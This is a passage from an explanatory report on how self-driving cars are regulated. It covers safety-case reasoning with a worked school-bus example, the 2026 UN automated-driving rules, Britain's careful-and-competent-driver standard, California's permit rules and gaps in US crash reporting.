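Requiring the best available technology would raise the standard as the leading system improved. By the 3/n rule, a new company could show that it matched Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes after 0.8 million miles without one. To show that it matched Waymo's own rate of 0.67 per million miles, it would need 4.5 million miles without one. A strict version of the requirement would keep out cars that are safer than human drivers but less safe than Waymo's. Excluding these cars would lead to more deaths where they would have replaced human drivers, but could prevent injuries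 where they would have replaced Waymo rides.

The standard of no unreasonable risk comes from engineering safety standards such as ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains that "safety" can mean that no risk is tolerable or that a sufficiently low risk is tolerable. Only the second meaning works for a car on open roads, because developers can reduce the risk but never eliminate it. The review warns that a law based on the first meaning could leave developers unsure of their duties or keep the technology off the road.

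Koopman objects that in practice this standard catches only identifiable defects. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Crashes might rise, but there might be no specific fault for a recall to correct. He therefore wants a car to meet several minimum requirements together, including a lower crash rate, obedience to traffic law and no added risk for any group. Once it meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for it to be perfect.

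### A safety case, step by step

Developers cannot prove most of these thresholds before release, so regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes it as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. A simplified example for a taxi fleet and stopped school buses could run as follows:

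1. The developer states the overall claim and its limits: the taxis pose no unreasonable risk on the surface streets of one city.
2. Engineers list the hazards. One is that a taxi passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing.
3. They set a limit for each hazard, here one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters.
4. They divide the claim into smaller ones that they can test: the taxi recognises the bus, it stays stopped, and remote staff give it correct answers.
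5. They attach evidence to each smaller claim, such as simulations, track tests and records of staff performance.
6. They add up the remaining risk, write down their assumptions, and judge whether the limit is met.
7. They decide what to monitor in service and which results would force them to reopen the case.

Suppose that the evidence supports these failure rates:

| Failure | Rate | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters |
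|---|---|---|
| The taxi does not recognise the bus | 1 in 5,000 encounters | 2 |
| It recognises the bus but leaves too early | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1 |
| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | 1 in 500 questions, with a question in every tenth encounter | 2 |
| Total | | 5 |

The total of 5 is within the limit of 10. If remote workers answered one question in 100 wrongly, their row would rise to 10 and the total to 13, so the case would fail. An assessor can therefore see which assumption matters most and ask for better evidence about it.

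The table omits any hazard that nobody thought of, so a well-organised safety case can still reach a false conclusion. The developer writes the case and has a commercial interest in its success, so outside assessors need to challenge it. A software change can also invalidate old evidence, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

### How the UN method combines different tests

On June 24, 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel UN Regulation on automated driving, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events for the authorities (UN News, 2026).

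The rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Japan's representative explained this to the UN's vehicle forum in March, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. A list of tests would be easier to apply consistently, but developers could tune their cars to it, and no list could cover every situation on open roads.

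| Part of the assessment | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | Poor control of software changes or slow handling of incidents | Faults that a well-run company has not noticed |
| Simulation | Failures in thousands of variations of a dangerous event | Errors in the models of sensors, cars or people |
| Track tests | How the real car brakes, steers and detects objects | Natural reactions of other road users |
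| Road tests | Problems in real traffic | Events too rare to occur during the test |
| Monitoring in service | Rare faults and changes over time | Harm that has to happen before anyone can record it |

Simulation, track tests and monitoring after release are most useful when assessors use them to check each other. If a simulated car fails when a pedestrian hesitates, engineers can repeat that event on a track. The result shows whether the failure is real and how accurate the simulator is. After release, monitoring can show whether pedestrians hesitate more often than the safety case assumed.

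According to Sidley, authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. For simulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists a "credibility framework" among its subjects. Engineers assess a simulator's credibility by first defining its purpose, because one that is good enough for choosing track tests may not be good enough to replace them. They then check that the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and compare its results with physical tests that they did not use to tune it (validation). Finally, they estimate how large the remaining error could be and leave a margin for it.

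Suppose that in 20 pairs of braking tests, the simulated car stopped at most 0.8 metres shorter than the real one. If it then stops 0.5 metres from a simulated pedestrian, the assessor should not count this as a pass, because the real car might have hit the person. Stopping 2 metres away leaves a reasonable margin. But with 20 pairs, the error could still be larger than 0.8 metres in up to about 14% of similar tests, and if every test was on a dry road, the results don't show how large the error is on wet roads.

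Regulators have not settled how to turn this uncertainty into general rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop on replacing some physical vehicle tests with virtual ones did not resolve questions about credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications authorities should have to judge simulations.

The standard of a competent and careful driver also leaves room for interpretation. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applied the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver or assess specific behaviours. This flexibility allows for differences between countries, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard in ways that are hard to compare.

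The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The treaty notice of July 30 from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect in late January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after its adoption in June. Countries have to write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law instead. Canada, for example, is expected to update its vehicle standards in the coming years. The international motoring federation, in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

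### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on May 20 that year, sets the legal framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. It requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British law already judges human driving by that standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

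The UK government published a draft statement of safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026 and will use the final principles to decide whether a vehicle can be authorised (Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation closed on September 9 (CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The principles draw on five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions (Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

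A good crash record would therefore not be enough to approve a car that often ignored school signs. But assessing behaviour requires more judgement than comparing crash rates. The system is also untested in practice. An older law, from 2018, let ministers list vehicles as automated, but they had listed none by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

### California's permits and targeted restrictions

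California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules the state adopted on April 28, 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case.

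The mileage requirement ensures some experience but cannot establish safety. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash are still compatible with a rate of up to 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case and from what happens after release.

For that later period, the rules give the state several tools:

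- The Department of Motor Vehicles can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving in certain weather.
- Police can issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation.
- Emergency officials can close an area to the cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.
- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Companies must report miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

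Targeted limits let the state address a particular danger without stopping an entire service. When the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company could continue its rides on surface streets. Such limits work best when a fault arises in a recognisable place or condition, and are less suitable when it could appear on any street.

Police have been able to issue the notices since July 1, 2026, and a company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He thought keeping a record of violations might motivate companies, but that the important question was what the state did with the record.

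### US federal law and the missing miles

US federal law does not require a company to show that its software drives safely before release. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have created a national framework for self-driving vehicles and made exemptions from the standards easier to obtain, but the Senate never passed it.

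A regulatory system that relies on fixing problems after release needs good data from the road. IIHS describes the crash reports collected under the Standing General Order as the only national source on crashes involving self-driving vehicles, but NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Before the IIHS researchers could estimate a crash rate, they had to remove hundreds of redundant records and about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred.

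Companies have no federal duty to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a human driver was in the car. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in July 2026 that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

California's new reporting rules will cover only miles driven in California, but more than two-thirds of the driverless miles that Tesla has published were in Austin, Texas. A national reporting requirement would be most useful if companies reported miles by city, type of road and software version, and separated driverless miles from supervised ones. Regulators could then compare each software version with the previous one, and check whether a car allowed on the road based on a safety case was as safe as its developer had claimed.
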